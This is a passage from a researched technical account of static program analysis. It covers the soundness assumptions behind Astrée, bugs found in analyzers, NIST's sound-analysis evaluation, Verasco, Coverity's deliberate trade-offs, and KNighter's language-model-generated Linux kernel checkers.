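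At least two of the 11 were not false alarms. In one case, the program divided by the sum of two hardware registers. It first tested that each register held at least 25, but the hardware can change a register between the test and the division, so the sum could be zero. In the other, the program converted a constant to a signed integer type too small to hold it. The C standard leaves the result of such a conversion to the compiler. Souyris and Delmas note that most compilers handle it properly, but they suggest rewriting the constant. Tuning the analyzer should not remove alarms like these, because they are correct.

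The engineers reduced the number of false alarms to zero, and Delmas and Souyris conclude that industrial users who aren't experts in static analysis can do this. That is true, but the engineers needed a new version of the tool to eliminate the `SYNC` alarms. They also needed another improvement from the developers for a second program, which formatted data and was at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. Delmas and Souyris also warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, and conclude that such a specialized tool requires a close relationship between one customer and one supplier.

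AbsInt lists the A380 among the aircraft for which Airbus has used Astrée. Its other examples of Astrée's use include a C version of the docking software for a European cargo spacecraft, control software for emergency generators in power plants, and a platform for controlling nuclear reactors. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) reports that by 2015 Airbus was running Astrée on control programs of up to 650,000 lines. Airbus planned to count the results as evidence for certification but did not do so yet, so the proofs were an addition to the usual reviews and tests.

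### Concurrent programs

The researchers found the limits of specialization when they moved to a harder family of programs. Many cockpit programs consist of a dozen or so threads, which are sequences of instructions that share memory and can interrupt one another. The instructions can run in far too many possible orders to check one by one. These programs also rely heavily on text strings, linked lists and nested loops. Airbus supplied a 1.6-million-line example for a project to build AstréeA, an analyzer intended to produce zero false alarms (ANR's *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*).

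AstréeA first analyzes each thread as if it ran alone and records which values the thread may write to shared variables. It then analyzes every thread again, assuming the others may write those values at any moment. This can produce new values, so AstréeA repeats the analysis until nothing changes, and only the final result is sound.

The early version kept one interval for each variable and thread, and it raised more than 12,000 alarms on an application with 15 threads. The researchers then specialized AstréeA as they had specialized Astrée. For example, some threads measure elapsed time by reading a shared clock twice and subtracting. This is safe only if other threads never turn the clock back, so the researchers added a domain that tracks which variables other threads can only increase. Miné, in *AstréeA*, distinguishes this kind of specialization from restriction. The analyzer can also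 use facts about how the operating system schedules threads, but users can switch this off to get a more general, less precise analysis.

The table compares the results with those Cousot and colleagues reported for the original family in 2005. The times are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different computers.

| Program | Lines of C | Time | Alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | 70,000 | 46 minutes | 0 |
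| Control program | 226,000 | 4 hours | 0 |
| Control program | 400,000 | 12 hours | 0 |
| First cockpit application | 2.1 million | 24 hours | 1,095 |
| Second cockpit application, earlier version | 1.9 million | 154 hours | 8,573 |
| Second cockpit application, later version | 2.1 million | 160 hours | 10,735 |

The two cockpit applications do similar jobs on different aircraft and share about a fifth of their hand-written code, but the second produced roughly eight to ten times as many alarms. Miné and Delmas attribute this to the greater effort put into specializing AstréeA for the first. General tools such as octagons carried over from Astrée, but the ellipsoid domain did not, because it was specific to control software. By 2015, AstréeA had proved none of these cockpit applications free of run-time errors. On the first, 99.94 percent of the lines had no alarm, but more than a thousand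 alarms still needed investigation. The commercial version of Astrée has since gained support for concurrent programs, including automotive software.

### How much of a program the analysis has to cover

Astrée only partly supports the hope of checking a large system for one property without fully understanding it, because checking even its narrow property requires analyzing the whole program. Blanchet and colleagues say they had to consider the values of all variables and could not ignore any part of the code without causing false alarms. For example, a division in one component may be safe only because of a limit in another, and that limit may depend on values from the previous tick.

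The loop invariant that Astrée worked out for their main program takes up more than 4.5 megabytes as text. It contains about 82,000 separate facts, including 1,900 about ellipses, and involves over 16,000 floating-point constants, of which at most 550 appear in the program itself.

None of these facts concerns the program's purpose, and the analysis would be the same if the variables had meaningless names. The designers did need to understand how the code calculates, since they could not have built the ellipsoid domain without recognizing a digital filter. They didn't need equal detail everywhere. Simple ranges covered every variable, but only 400 small octagons improved the analysis.

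For some other properties, an analyzer really can ignore most of the program. Microsoft's SLAM checks whether device drivers follow the rules for calling the operating system. Microsoft later turned it into a tool for Windows developers, Static Driver Verifier. A typical rule says that a driver must not acquire a lock that it already holds or release one that it doesn't hold. Consider this fragment:

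```c
if (pending) acquire(&lock);
copy_data(buffer, n);
if (pending) release(&lock);
```

SLAM begins with a coarse model that tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. It treats every other condition as unknown, so either branch may run. In this model, the driver could skip the first line and still release the lock on the last. SLAM then checks that path against the real code and finds it impossible, because `pending` would have to be both false and true. It adds the value of `pending` to the model and checks the fragment again, and the fragment passes. If `copy_data` changes neither `pending` nor the lock, it could contain thousands of lines of arithmetic without affecting the result.

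Leaving out data in this way is sound because the model allows every value the data could have. It would also be sound for Astrée's property, but the analyzer would raise an alarm at almost every division, because a divisor that can have any value can be zero. Blanchet and colleagues considered the approach used by SLAM and similar tools and found that it didn't suit their programs. That approach adds facts one at a time, which works well when the missing fact is something the program already tests, such as the value of `pending`. Deriving the equation of an ellipse from a series of failed proofs is much harder for a tool.

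The check on the lock also depends on `copy_data` never writing past the end of `buffer`, which the check doesn't verify. Such a write could overwrite `pending` or the lock itself, and the proof would no longer hold. To rule out such a write, an analyzer has to check array bounds, which means tracking `n` and whatever determines its value.

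## What a soundness proof assumes and leaves unchecked

Astrée's proofs depend on conditions that the analyzer does not verify, most of which people vouch for instead. "Proved free of run-time errors" means that no run-time error occurs if the inputs stay within their declared ranges, the models that replace missing code cover all of that code's possible behavior, and the program stops within its maximum running time. The compiler and processor must also behave as modeled in the analyzer, and the analyzer must not have a bug that hides an error.

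### What the Airbus engineers supplied

Before they could run Astrée on their 200,000-line control program, Delmas and Souyris had to describe the program's surroundings. They declared a range for every hardware input. They rewrote some assembly functions in C and removed others. They also replaced the library's sine and cosine with stand-ins like this one:

```c
double sin(double x) {
    double y;
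    __ASTREE_known_fact((y >= -1.0));
    __ASTREE_known_fact((y <= 1.0));
    return y;
}
```

This function returns an unknown number instead of computing a sine, and the two directives make Astrée assume that the number lies between −1 and 1. The model is very loose, which is safe. If the program divided by `sin(x)*sin(x) + cos(x)*cos(x)`, which is always close to 1, Astrée could not rule out a divisor of zero, and the worst result would be a false alarm.

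A model of a library function can hide an error if its range is too narrow. Suppose the program stores a sine in `s` and then computes `sqrt(1 - s*s)`. If the model limits `s` to values between −1 and 1, the argument is never negative, so Astrée raises no alarm. But if the real function ever returned 1.0000001 because of rounding, the program would take the square root of about −0.0000002. A good library won't do this, but Astrée doesn't analyze the library's code, so it can't check. Removing assembly code can hide errors too. If a removed routine writes to a global variable, Astrée's range for that variable may not include the value it writes.

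Some input ranges are safer to assume than others. A 12-bit sensor interface can deliver only numbers from 0 to 4,095, even if the sensor breaks. A limit on how fast the vehicle can move is a claim about the physical world, and a claim of this kind failed on Ariane 5. Engineers can avoid such claims by declaring the full range the hardware can deliver, but they will probably get more false alarms.

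The limit of 3,600,000 clock ticks, or ten hours, is also an assumption about how long people keep the aircraft running. For a simple counter the margin is large, because a 32-bit integer that goes up by one every 10 milliseconds takes about 248 days to overflow, but aircraft can stay powered that long. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to switch off its electrical power periodically, because a counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days and could cut all AC power. Rounding errors could become a problem sooner. The bound in the earlier example, which grew from 20 to 30.7 over ten hours, would exceed the largest single-precision number after about 83 days.

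### The compiler and the processor

Astrée analyzes C source code, but the aircraft runs machine code, and the C standard leaves many decisions to the compiler. In *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, a 2019 talk for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Black notes that the term "implementation-defined" occurs almost 200 times in the 2011 version of the standard. The analysis depends on how large an `int` is, how the compiler arranges a structure in memory and how the processor rounds a floating-point sum.

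The analyzer must also match how the compiled program shifts a negative number's bits to the right. On most machines, `-8 >> 1` gives −4, because the processor fills the empty leftmost bit with a copy of the sign bit. If the compiler filled it with a zero instead, the 32-bit result would be 2,147,483,644. An analyzer that assumes the first behavior could prove that `a[(-8 >> 1) + 4]` reads the first element of an array, while a program compiled with the second would read far outside the array.

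Even with the right settings, a compiler bug can introduce an error that isn't in the source code, so no analysis of the source can find it. Tests on the real hardware can find such errors, which is one reason to keep testing software that has passed analysis.

### A wrong command without a run-time error

Suppose all these conditions hold. The following controller is meant to bring an aircraft's nose to a target angle. The nose's current angle and the target angle both lie between −90 and 90 degrees, and a positive command raises the nose.

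```c
float command(float target, float pitch) {
    float error = pitch - target;   /* should be target - pitch */
    float c = 0.5f * error;
    if (c > 20.0f)  c = 20.0f;
    if (c < -20.0f) c = -20.0f;
    return c;
}
```

If the nose is at 5 degrees and the target is 2, the command should be −1.5 to lower the nose, but the program returns +1.5. The nose rises, the error grows, and each command is larger than the last until the controller holds the nose-up command at its limit of 20.

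Interval analysis bounds `error` between −180 and 180 and the result between −20 and 20. Nothing overflows and there is no division. The corrected program has the same ranges, so a check for run-time errors gives the same result for both.

An engineer could add a rule that the command must not be positive when `pitch` is above `target`. An analyzer that tracks the difference between the two angles could then prove that the corrected program obeys the rule, and would raise an alarm on this one. But someone has to think of the rule and get its sign right.

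### Soundiness

Analyzers for general-purpose languages usually don't handle every language feature soundly. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that wasn't deliberately unsound in some way. They called the usual compromise "soundiness". A soundy analyzer over-approximates most of the language but ignores some possible effects of a few features that specialists know are difficult to analyze.

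One such feature is reflection, which lets a Java program call a method whose name is stored in a string. If the string comes from a configuration file, the analyzer can't determine which method will run. A sound analyzer would have to assume that any method might run and change any data it can reach. It could then prove very little and would raise alarms almost everywhere. A soundy analyzer may instead assume that the call does nothing, unless it can work out the string. Analyzers often treat JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a string as code, the same way. Most C analyzers ignore `setjmp` and `longjmp`, which let a program jump back to a point it has already left.

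Astrée largely avoids such exceptions by accepting a smaller language. When a tool rejects a program for using recursion, the user knows that there is no proof, whereas a tool that skips a call to `eval` can give a clean result without the user knowing that part of the program wasn't analyzed.

Livshits and colleagues complained that papers often mention exceptions to soundness only in passing, so a casual reader takes the analysis to be sound. An analyzer that ignores reflection will probably leave out most of the code in the programming environment Eclipse. Declaring an analysis "sound except for `eval`" is also not enough, because nearly all large JavaScript programs use `eval`. Livshits and colleagues therefore asked researchers to name each exception, measure how much it matters for the programs they analyze, and compare the results with what those programs do when they run.

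In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015) measured how often programs violate the unsound assumptions made by Clousot, an analyzer for Microsoft's .NET languages. They added checks for violations to six open-source projects. Clousot had analyzed only 33 percent of the methods without making an unsound assumption. Actual runs violated an assumption in 2 to 26 percent of the rest. Christakis and colleagues inspected the methods where this happened by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed as a result. The unsound assumptions therefore did little harm in these projects, which nobody could have learned from a list of the assumptions alone.

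A stated exception is most useful if the user can check whether it applies. A simple search finds every call to `longjmp`, but it is much harder to check whether a C program ever converts a pointer in a way the analyzer doesn't model. The user manual of Frama-C, an open-source platform for analyzing C programs, has sections on the C features the platform doesn't support and the kinds of undefined behavior it doesn't handle, so users at least know where to look.

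### Bugs in the analyzers

A soundness proof on paper covers an analyzer's design, but the implementation can still contain mistakes. *Automatically Testing Implementations of Numerical Abstract Domains* (Bugariu, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2018) looks for them by testing implementations against the mathematical properties of abstract domains. For example, a join of [0, 0] and [2, 2] that returned [0, 1] would reveal a bug, because the result leaves out 2. The tests found several previously unknown soundness and precision errors in widely used domains.

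Later researchers tested whole analyzers. Fleischmann, Kaindlstorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Based Test Oracles for Program Analyzers*, generated C programs from logical formulas. If the formula has a solution, some input makes the program reach an error, so an analyzer that passes the program is wrong. Their tool found 30 soundness and precision issues in 11 well-known analyzers. One was in CPAchecker, on a program equivalent to this:

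```c
unsigned int x = any_value();
if (x < 10) return 0;
if (x > 21) return 0;
if (20 / x >= 2) return 0;
if (x < 21) return 0;
error();
```

After the first two tests, `x` lies in [10, 21]. The third test removes only 10, because 20 divided by 11 already rounds down to 1, so the interval should become [11, 21]. CPAchecker's invariant generator instead computed [20, 20], which implied that the program always returns on the next line, and so missed the error that occurs when `x` is 21. The fault was in one step that broke the soundness condition by leaving out states that can occur, not in the general theory of abstract interpretation.

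Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues (2024), in *Interrogation Testing of Program Analyzers for Soundness and Precision Issues*, looked for analyzers that produce contradictory results. They ran the analyzer ESBMC on a program that asserts `f < 1.0 || f > -1.0` for an arbitrary floating-point number `f`. Every ordinary number satisfies this assertion, but NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) does not. ESBMC passed the program. It reported the failure when the researchers weakened a later assertion, which should have made no difference, and also when they deleted a line that printed `f`.

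Researchers found 24 issues in eight mature analyzers, and the analyzers' developers confirmed 23 of them. Sixteen of the 24 affected soundness, and seven of the eight analyzers had at least one of these. A tool with a sound design can therefore pass a faulty program of fewer than ten lines. The counts don't measure how often the tools miss errors in ordinary code, because the researchers generated programs to provoke mistakes.

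Some bugs appear when programmers tidy up old code, and CiaoPP, an analyzer of more than half a million lines, has been in development for decades. *Checkification* (Ferreiro, Casso and colleagues, 2025) tested it by turning each fact it inferred into a run-time check and running the analyzed programs, mostly on random inputs. If a check failed, either the analyzer or the check was wrong. The paper lists 21 defects, 17 of them new. Ten were in abstract domains and five were in the run-time checks.

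In one case, someone had accidentally deleted a line describing the library function that computes the length of a list. CiaoPP then inferred that certain calls to this function could never succeed and that the code after them was unreachable. This mistake is dangerous because an analyzer raises no alarms in code it has marked as unreachable. Another defect came from a revision that mostly renamed things.

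Ferreiro and colleagues report no bugs in the most mature domains, which suggests that long use removes many bugs. But at least two of the defects affected a domain they rate as mature. Other researchers have used a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) to check CiaoPP's central algorithm, but nobody has verified the code that implements it.

Rare bugs in an analyzer matter more when attackers are looking for them. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A static analyzer called the verifier first checks that each program is safe to run. If the verifier computes too narrow a range for the values a variable can take, an attacker can write a program that passes the check and then reads or overwrites the kernel's memory. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021)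 cites several reports of such holes, including one from 2020 that gave attackers privileges they should not have had.

Researchers have since proved parts of the verifier's range analysis correct. But *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes the soundness of the whole verifier as an open problem, made harder by the many changes in every kernel release.

### NIST's Ockham evaluation

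NIST has tested whether analyzers described as sound are in fact sound. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black and Walia, 2020) sets three conditions. The tool's makers must claim that its findings are always correct. The tool must produce findings for most of the relevant sites in a program, which NIST set at 75 percent or more. A site is a place where the error in question could occur, such as a division when the error is division by zero. A single incorrect finding disqualifies the tool.

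AbsInt's *Astrée satisfies NIST's sound-analysis criteria* defines a finding as either a correct report of a buggy site or a correct site passed without an alarm. Suppose a program has 100 divisions, of which 10 can fail. A tool that flags those 10 and 20 safe ones has 80 findings and meets the threshold. A tool that flags all 100 misses no bugs but has only 10 findings, so it fails. The threshold therefore excludes analyzers that are sound only because they flag everything, though a tool has to reach it for only one class of error and one test case. A tool that passes even one of the 10 bad divisions is disqualified.

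The test programs came from Juliet 1.3, a collection of small artificial C programs. Each has about 200 lines and contains one function with a deliberate bug and at least one similar function without it. A file called the manifest lists where the bugs are. Black says the evaluators considered 19,142 buggy sites and extracted 46,651 warnings from the tools' output. Two tools satisfied the criteria: Astrée and Frama-C with its Eva plug-in, which computes the possible values of variables by abstract interpretation. According to AbsInt, Astrée reported all 18,954 buggy sites in the 28 sets of tests the evaluators ran it on.

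When a tool's output disagreed with the manifest, which served as the answer key, the evaluators examined the code. In thousands of cases the manifest was wrong, even though the people who wrote the test programs had put the bugs in on purpose. The evaluators also found several systematic mistakes in the programs themselves. Maroneze (2019), in *SATE VI Workshop*, recalls that Frama-C also satisfied the criteria in the previous round and turned up hundreds of errors in the test material.

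The corrections make the result more impressive but the test less independent. The evaluators corrected the key after seeing the tools' answers, and they would not have noticed a bug that both the key and the tools had missed. They also ran the tools with help from the tools' makers. The Frama-C tests covered only part of the collection. Frama-C's *SATE VI* explains that its developers left out C++ and Windows-specific programs, and that Eva detects only bugs related to run-time errors.

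Passing the evaluation is good evidence that a tool handles common bugs in small programs, but weaker evidence that it handles unusual code, such as the NaN comparison that ESBMC got wrong. The eight analyzers that Kaindlstorfer and colleagues tested did not include Astrée or Frama-C.

### An analyzer with a machine-checked proof

Tests can't prove that an analyzer has no bugs, so Jourdan, Laporte and colleagues proved an analyzer's code correct in *A Formally-Verified C Static Analyzer* (2015). Their analyzer, Verasco, checks C programs for run-time errors by abstract interpretation and, like Astrée, excludes recursion and dynamic memory allocation. They wrote it in the language of Coq, a proof assistant, which checked their proof that Verasco never passes a program with such an error. A mistake like CPAchecker's [20, 20] would have made the proof fail.

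Verasco's soundness proof leaves some calculations unverified. An unverified program carries out the difficult operations on polyhedra and supplies evidence for each result, which a small verified checker accepts or rejects. If the unverified program has a bug, Verasco may lose precision or fail to finish, but it won't accept a false result. Similarly, for loop invariants, only the check on each candidate has to be correct.

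Verasco also works with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers used Coq to prove that the compiled program behaves like the source. Together, that proof and Verasco's soundness proof remove much of the need to trust the compiler. They also make mistakes in the mathematical definition of C less serious, because the analyzer and the compiler share one definition and the combined guarantee is about the assembly code that CompCert produces.

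The proof still assumes that Coq's proof checker is correct, and so are the tools that turn Verasco from a Coq development into an executable program. It also assumes that the assembler and linker translate CompCert's output faithfully, and that the processor matches the mathematical description of its instructions. Someone still has to declare the input ranges. The proof does not limit how many false alarms Verasco raises. By 2015, Verasco's developers had tried it only on programs far smaller than those Airbus had analyzed with Astrée.

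Checking evidence from an untrusted program may suit the Linux kernel, where the verifier changes too often for anyone to keep a complete proof up to date. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker that runs inside the kernel and handles eBPF programs that come with their own safety proofs. The kernel has to trust only the checker, so the software that finds the proofs can be as complicated as necessary.

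## Deliberate unsoundness in Coverity

The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug-finder, gave up proving the absence of bugs because they wanted one tool to work on any company's code. Their engineers often had only a few hours to get it working on a new codebase, while Astrée's designers spent years fitting an analyzer to one family of programs. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block et al., 2010) describes a typical sales visit, in which an engineer ran the tool on code that nobody at Coverity had seen, often millions of lines, and presented the results almost immediately.

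Any given company's code may use recursion, dynamic memory, assembly language and anything else its compiler accepts. A sound analyzer would either reject such a program or raise many alarms, but an unsound one can skip whatever it handles badly. Bessey and colleagues say they ignored constructs that caused many false alarms or made the analysis too complex, and sometimes skipped whole functions or files.

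Coverity began as a research tool in Dawson Engler's group at Stanford University, and the researchers turned it into a product in 2002. By December 2009, about 700 customers with more than a billion lines of code in total had licensed it.

### Following a lock along each path

One rule the Stanford researchers checked is that a program must release any lock it acquires. A lock keeps two threads from changing the same data at once. A thread acquires the lock before it touches the data, and other threads wait until it releases the lock. If a function returns without releasing it, the next thread may wait forever.

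Hallem, Chelf and colleagues (2002), in *A System and Language for Building System-Specific, Static Analyses*, wrote a checker for this rule in about 20 lines. It is a state machine, meaning a small set of states with rules for moving between them. The checker tracks each lock separately:

| State of the lock | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not known to be held | acquires it | state becomes "held" |
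| Not known to be held | releases it | report: lock was not held |
| Held | acquires it again | report: lock acquired twice |
| Held | releases it | state becomes "released" |
| Held | reaches the end of the path | report: lock still held |

Some functions try to acquire a lock and return 0 if another thread has it. After such a call, the checker marks the lock as held only on the branch where the attempt succeeded.

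An earlier version of the checker treated the end of each function as the end of a path. Engler, Chelf and colleagues, in *Checking System Rules Using System-Specific, Programmer-Written Compiler Extensions* (2000), applied it to Linux and found a bug like this one in a driver for plug-in cards:

```c
int remove_client(struct socket *s, struct client *c) {
    lock(&s->lock);
    if (!is_registered(s, c))
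        return BAD_HANDLE;
    detach(s, c);
    unlock(&s->lock);
    return 0;
}
```

The first statement puts the lock in the "held" state. At the `if`, the analyzer copies this state to both branches and follows them one at a time. One branch returns with the lock still held, so the analyzer reports an error. It reports none on the other branch, which releases the lock before returning. Linux developers fixed the original bug.

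This checker and a similar one for interrupts reported 82 likely bugs and 201 false alarms, not counting two files that caused many false alarms. In 35 of the false alarms, the analyzer had followed an impossible path. Typically, the code acquired and released a lock under the same condition, as in the `pending` example that SLAM handles by refining its model. The Stanford researchers later used a remedy that takes less computation: their analyzer records simple facts from the tests on a path, such as "`x` is not 0", and drops any later branch that contradicts them.

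### Bugs lost to shortcuts

A function with 20 `if` statements in a row can have 2^20 paths, or about a million. To avoid following them all, the analyzer records the states in which it has reached each block of code. If it reaches a block again in the same state, it stops following that path, because the checker would only repeat its earlier results. A single lock has only a few states, so the analyzer visits each block a few times at most.

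This saving shrinks when the analyzer tracks many facts at once, because they can occur in a huge number of combinations. In the 2008 talk *A couple billion lines of code later*, Chou, Chelf and colleagues describe a shortcut that Coverity used. The analyzer pools all the facts from its earlier visits to a block. It stops following a new path if every fact on that path is already in the pool, even if those facts have never occurred together.

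The following code shows how this can make the analyzer miss a bug. Suppose it tracks the values of `a` and `b` as well as the lock.

```c
int a = 0, b = 0;
lock(&l);
if (p) a = 1;
if (q) b = 1;
if (a && b) return -1;    /* lock still held */
unlock(&l);
return 0;
```

Only a path on which `p` and `q` are both true reaches the faulty return. If the analyzer takes the false branch of each `if` first, it reaches the last test with `(a, b)` equal to (0, 0), then (0, 1), then (1, 0). The pool then contains both values for `a` and both for `b`, so when the analyzer arrives with (1, 1), it finds nothing new and stops just before the bug. If it takes the true branches first, it arrives with (1, 1) on its first visit and finds the bug.

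Coverity's developers made this kind of change between versions 2.0 and 3.0, when they switched from exploring true branches first to exploring false branches first. The number of reported errors fluctuated by 20 percent. Chou and colleagues also recall losing a very large sale because the tool missed one division by zero, although it had found many other bugs in the customer's code.

The Stanford analyzer could also miss bugs involving function calls, because by default it silently skipped any call to a function whose code it didn't have. If that function acquired a lock, the checker never entered the "held" state and couldn't detect the caller's failure to release it.

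The early checkers also ignored aliases, which are different names for the same piece of memory. Suppose `a` and `b` point to the same object, and a thread runs `lock(&a->lock)` followed by `lock(&b->lock)`. The thread waits forever for a lock it already holds, but the checker treats the two as separate locks and reports nothing. Engler and colleagues accepted missing such bugs and described most of their extensions as checkers rather than verifiers.

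### Rules that a compiler doesn't have

A C compiler doesn't check that locks are released, because it treats `lock` and `unlock` as ordinary functions. The 2000 paper's main proposal was that people who know a system's rules should write small checkers for them. Many of these rules apply to only one system. In Linux, for example, a thread that holds a spin lock must not call a function that can sleep. Other threads wait for a spin lock by checking it repeatedly, so if the holder goes to sleep, a thread waiting on the same processor may keep checking forever.

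To enforce this rule, Engler and colleagues compiled a list of about 3,000 kernel functions that could sleep, either directly or through a function they call. A short checker then reported any call to a listed function while a spin lock was held or interrupts were off. It found 123 errors and raised eight false alarms. Beside one of the errors, a programmer had written in a comment, in capitals, that the code wasn't allowed to do this.

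The researchers' checkers found roughly 500 errors across four systems. Most of the checkers were under 100 lines long, and the people who wrote them had only a passing familiarity with the systems being checked. The kind of rule a checker enforces is easier to state once than to obey on every path. The researchers showed an experienced Linux programmer the disk-driver bug from the first section, where a function returns with interrupts off. The programmer needed more than 20 minutes to examine just one of the nine call chains leading to that function.

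### Rules inferred from the code

Most of the rules in a system like Linux are not written down anywhere. Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), therefore looked for ways to find errors without knowing the rules in advance. They treated code as evidence of what its programmer believed. Some beliefs follow directly from the code, and two that contradict each other reveal a mistake:

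```c
if (card == NULL)
    printf("card %d is missing\n", card->number);
```

Inside the branch, `card` is null, meaning it points to nothing, but the second line reads a number through it. In Linux, a checker for this pattern found 79 bugs and raised 26 false alarms. A checker for the reverse order, where code uses a pointer before testing whether it is null, found 102 bugs and raised only four false alarms.

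Code that can never run is another kind of contradiction, since a programmer who writes a branch presumably expects it to run. Chou and colleagues describe a trial of Coverity at a company that made chemotherapy machines. In a simplified version of the company's code, one branch handled tube 0, and the next, evidently meant for tube 1, tested for tube 0 again. For tube 1, the program therefore passed variables it had never set to the function that mixes the drugs, and people ran out of the meeting to fix the bug.

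Other beliefs are only probable. If a call to `a` usually comes before a call to `b`, the two may belong together, like acquiring and releasing a lock, or the order may be a coincidence. The researchers' checker assumes that every plausible pair is a rule, and counts how often the code follows it. It then ranks the violations with the statistic

z = (e/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of times the rule could apply, e is the number of times the code follows it, and p is a baseline rate, usually 0.9. The denominator is the standard error, which is the typical chance variation in e/n if code followed the rule 90 percent of the time. The statistic therefore measures how many standard errors the observed rate lies above 90 percent.

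If the code follows a rule in 990 of 1,000 cases, z is 0.09/√(0.09/1000), or about 9.5. Smaller samples and lower rates score less:

| Cases that follow the rule | Rate | z |
|---|---|---|
| 990 of 1,000 | 99% | 9.5 |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 3.0 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | −42 |

Someone reading the reports starts with the ten violations of the first rule, because they are the most likely to be errors. Further down the list, more of the "rules" are coincidences, and the reader stops when too many reports are false. The researchers had first tried treating every belief above a fixed score as a rule, but a low threshold produced too many false alarms and a high one left nothing interesting, so they ranked the errors instead.

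The score is useful for ordering reports but shouldn't be read as a probability, because the formula treats each case as independent evidence and programmers copy code. In one Linux sound driver, a function returned early without releasing the main kernel lock, and programmers had copied the mistake into four other drivers. The method also depends on most programmers being right. If nearly everyone forgets a step, the checker can't infer from their code that the step is required.

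The researchers extracted about 130,000 distinct call sequences from Linux to find functions that belong in pairs. They gave extra weight to names containing words such as "lock" and "release". The checker found 23 errors and raised 11 false alarms.

A similar checker, which inferred which functions can fail, led the researchers to an error they hadn't thought to look for. On failure, the function `seg_alloc` returned an error code encoded as a pointer, which callers had to detect with a special test. The checker wrongly flagged a caller that did this correctly, because it had inferred from another caller's test for null that `seg_alloc` returned null on failure. The other caller had the bug. Its test could never detect a failure, so the kernel would write to memory using the error code as a pointer.

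Coverity kept the checks for contradictions but, as of the 2008 talk, had left out statistical inference and ranking. Customers wanted the same results from one run to the next, but with inferred rules, a change in one file can alter the reports about another. Chou and colleagues thought leaving out inference and ranking gave up a tenfold gain.

### Checkers written by a language model

Old bug fixes are another source of rules. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn past Linux patches into checkers. For each patch, the model describes the mistake, plans how to detect it and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, an open-source tool that also follows paths through code. KNighter then runs the checker on the affected files before and after the fix, and keeps the checker only if the fix reduces the number of warnings.

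The checker then scans the whole kernel, and the model judges a sample of the warnings. If too many look false, the model revises the checker. KNighter accepts the revision only if it removes those false alarms and still distinguishes the buggy version from the fixed one.

One patch added a missing test after a call to `devm_kzalloc`, which allocates memory and returns null on failure. The resulting checker marks the returned pointer as untested, removes the mark when the code tests it, and reports any use of a pointer still marked. At first it raised a false alarm on code that wrapped the test in `unlikely()`, which is only a compiler hint about the likely outcome, and the model corrected this. The checker found three new bugs. Linux contains more than 7,000 uses of `devm_kzalloc`, so having a language model read the code around each one would be expensive, whereas a finished checker needs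 only ordinary computing time.

Given 61 patches, KNighter produced 37 checkers that passed all its tests, at about 24 cents per patch. Yang and colleagues examined 90 warnings the model had labeled as bugs, and 61 were real. Adding another 100 patches for null-pointer errors brought the total to 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for an average of 4.3 years. Developers confirmed 77 of them and fixed 57. Smatch, a bug-finder with hand-written checkers for the kernel, had found none of the real bugs that Yang and colleagues included in their comparison.

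Passing the before-and-after test shows only that a checker recognizes one example of a mistake. Sixteen of the 37 checkers found nothing in the rest of the kernel. KNighter also failed to produce a valid checker for seven of the 12 patches that fixed buffer overflows or uses of freed memory. These bugs often depend on exact sizes or thread timing. The experiments mainly used o3-mini, which later models have far surpassed, so the method can probably do better now.

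### No Check = No Bug

Even a good checker can't find bugs in code it doesn't check. Bessey and colleagues call this the fundamental law of bug finding, "No Check = No Bug". They learned that the amount of code they could get through the tool mattered more than almost anything else.

The first difficulty was finding the code to check. Large companies built their software with elaborate homemade scripts and refused to let Coverity's engineers change them. The first version of the product recorded the commands that a build printed, replaced the compiler's name with Coverity's and ran the commands again. One customer reported that the tool had checked only 10,000 lines of a three-million-line system. Another had to reinstall Linux because the tool misread a directory name and a clean-up command then deleted every file on the machine.

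Coverity's engineers solved most of these problems by starting the customer's normal build and intercepting every request it made to the operating system. They could then see which files the build compiled and with what settings. Chou and colleagues suggest that, in the early 2000s, this technique may have mattered more than the quality of the analysis.

The tool then had to parse the code, and Bessey and colleagues concluded that "the C language does not exist". Programmers write whatever their compiler accepts, and compilers differ in what they accept. One customer's code declared a function with two parameters of the same name, `void foo(int a, int a)`. Another wrote a number as `0xdead_beef`, with an underscore to make it easier to read. Standard C forbids both. If such a line is in a header that many files include, a strict parser rejects all those files and the tool finds no bugs in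 them.

Coverity used a commercial parser that its supplier had been developing since 1989, and still had to modify it in more than 400 places. For each of 18 common compilers, the engineers also wrote between 160 and 1,848 lines of code to convert its version of C into something the parser could read. This code usually just deleted the constructs the parser couldn't handle. A bug-finder can still work after such deletions, but a sound analyzer would need to model whatever the deleted code might do. Verasco's proof relies on one mathematical definition of C, which would not describe the versions of C these compilers accept.

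The need for speed also limited the analysis, because most customers ran Coverity in a nightly build and wanted it to finish within 12 hours. Those with more than ten million lines of code reluctantly accepted 24. Bessey and colleagues give 1,400 lines a minute as the minimum, enough for a million lines in 12 hours. Ten million lines in 24 hours requires about 7,000 a minute. By comparison, Astrée's 12-hour run on 400,000 lines in 2005 averaged about 560 lines a minute.

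### Is soundness worth the cost?

One of the best-known bugs Coverity found was caught by a checker that a developer, Scott McPeak, wrote as a quick exercise to learn the system. The X Window System, which draws windows on Unix and Linux screens, was supposed to reject risky options when an ordinary user ran it with administrator privileges. The test for those privileges should have been `geteuid() == 0`, which calls a function and compares the result with 0. Instead, the code had `geteuid == 0`, which compares the function's address with 0. The two are never equal, so the program never rejected the options, and local users could take full control of the machine.

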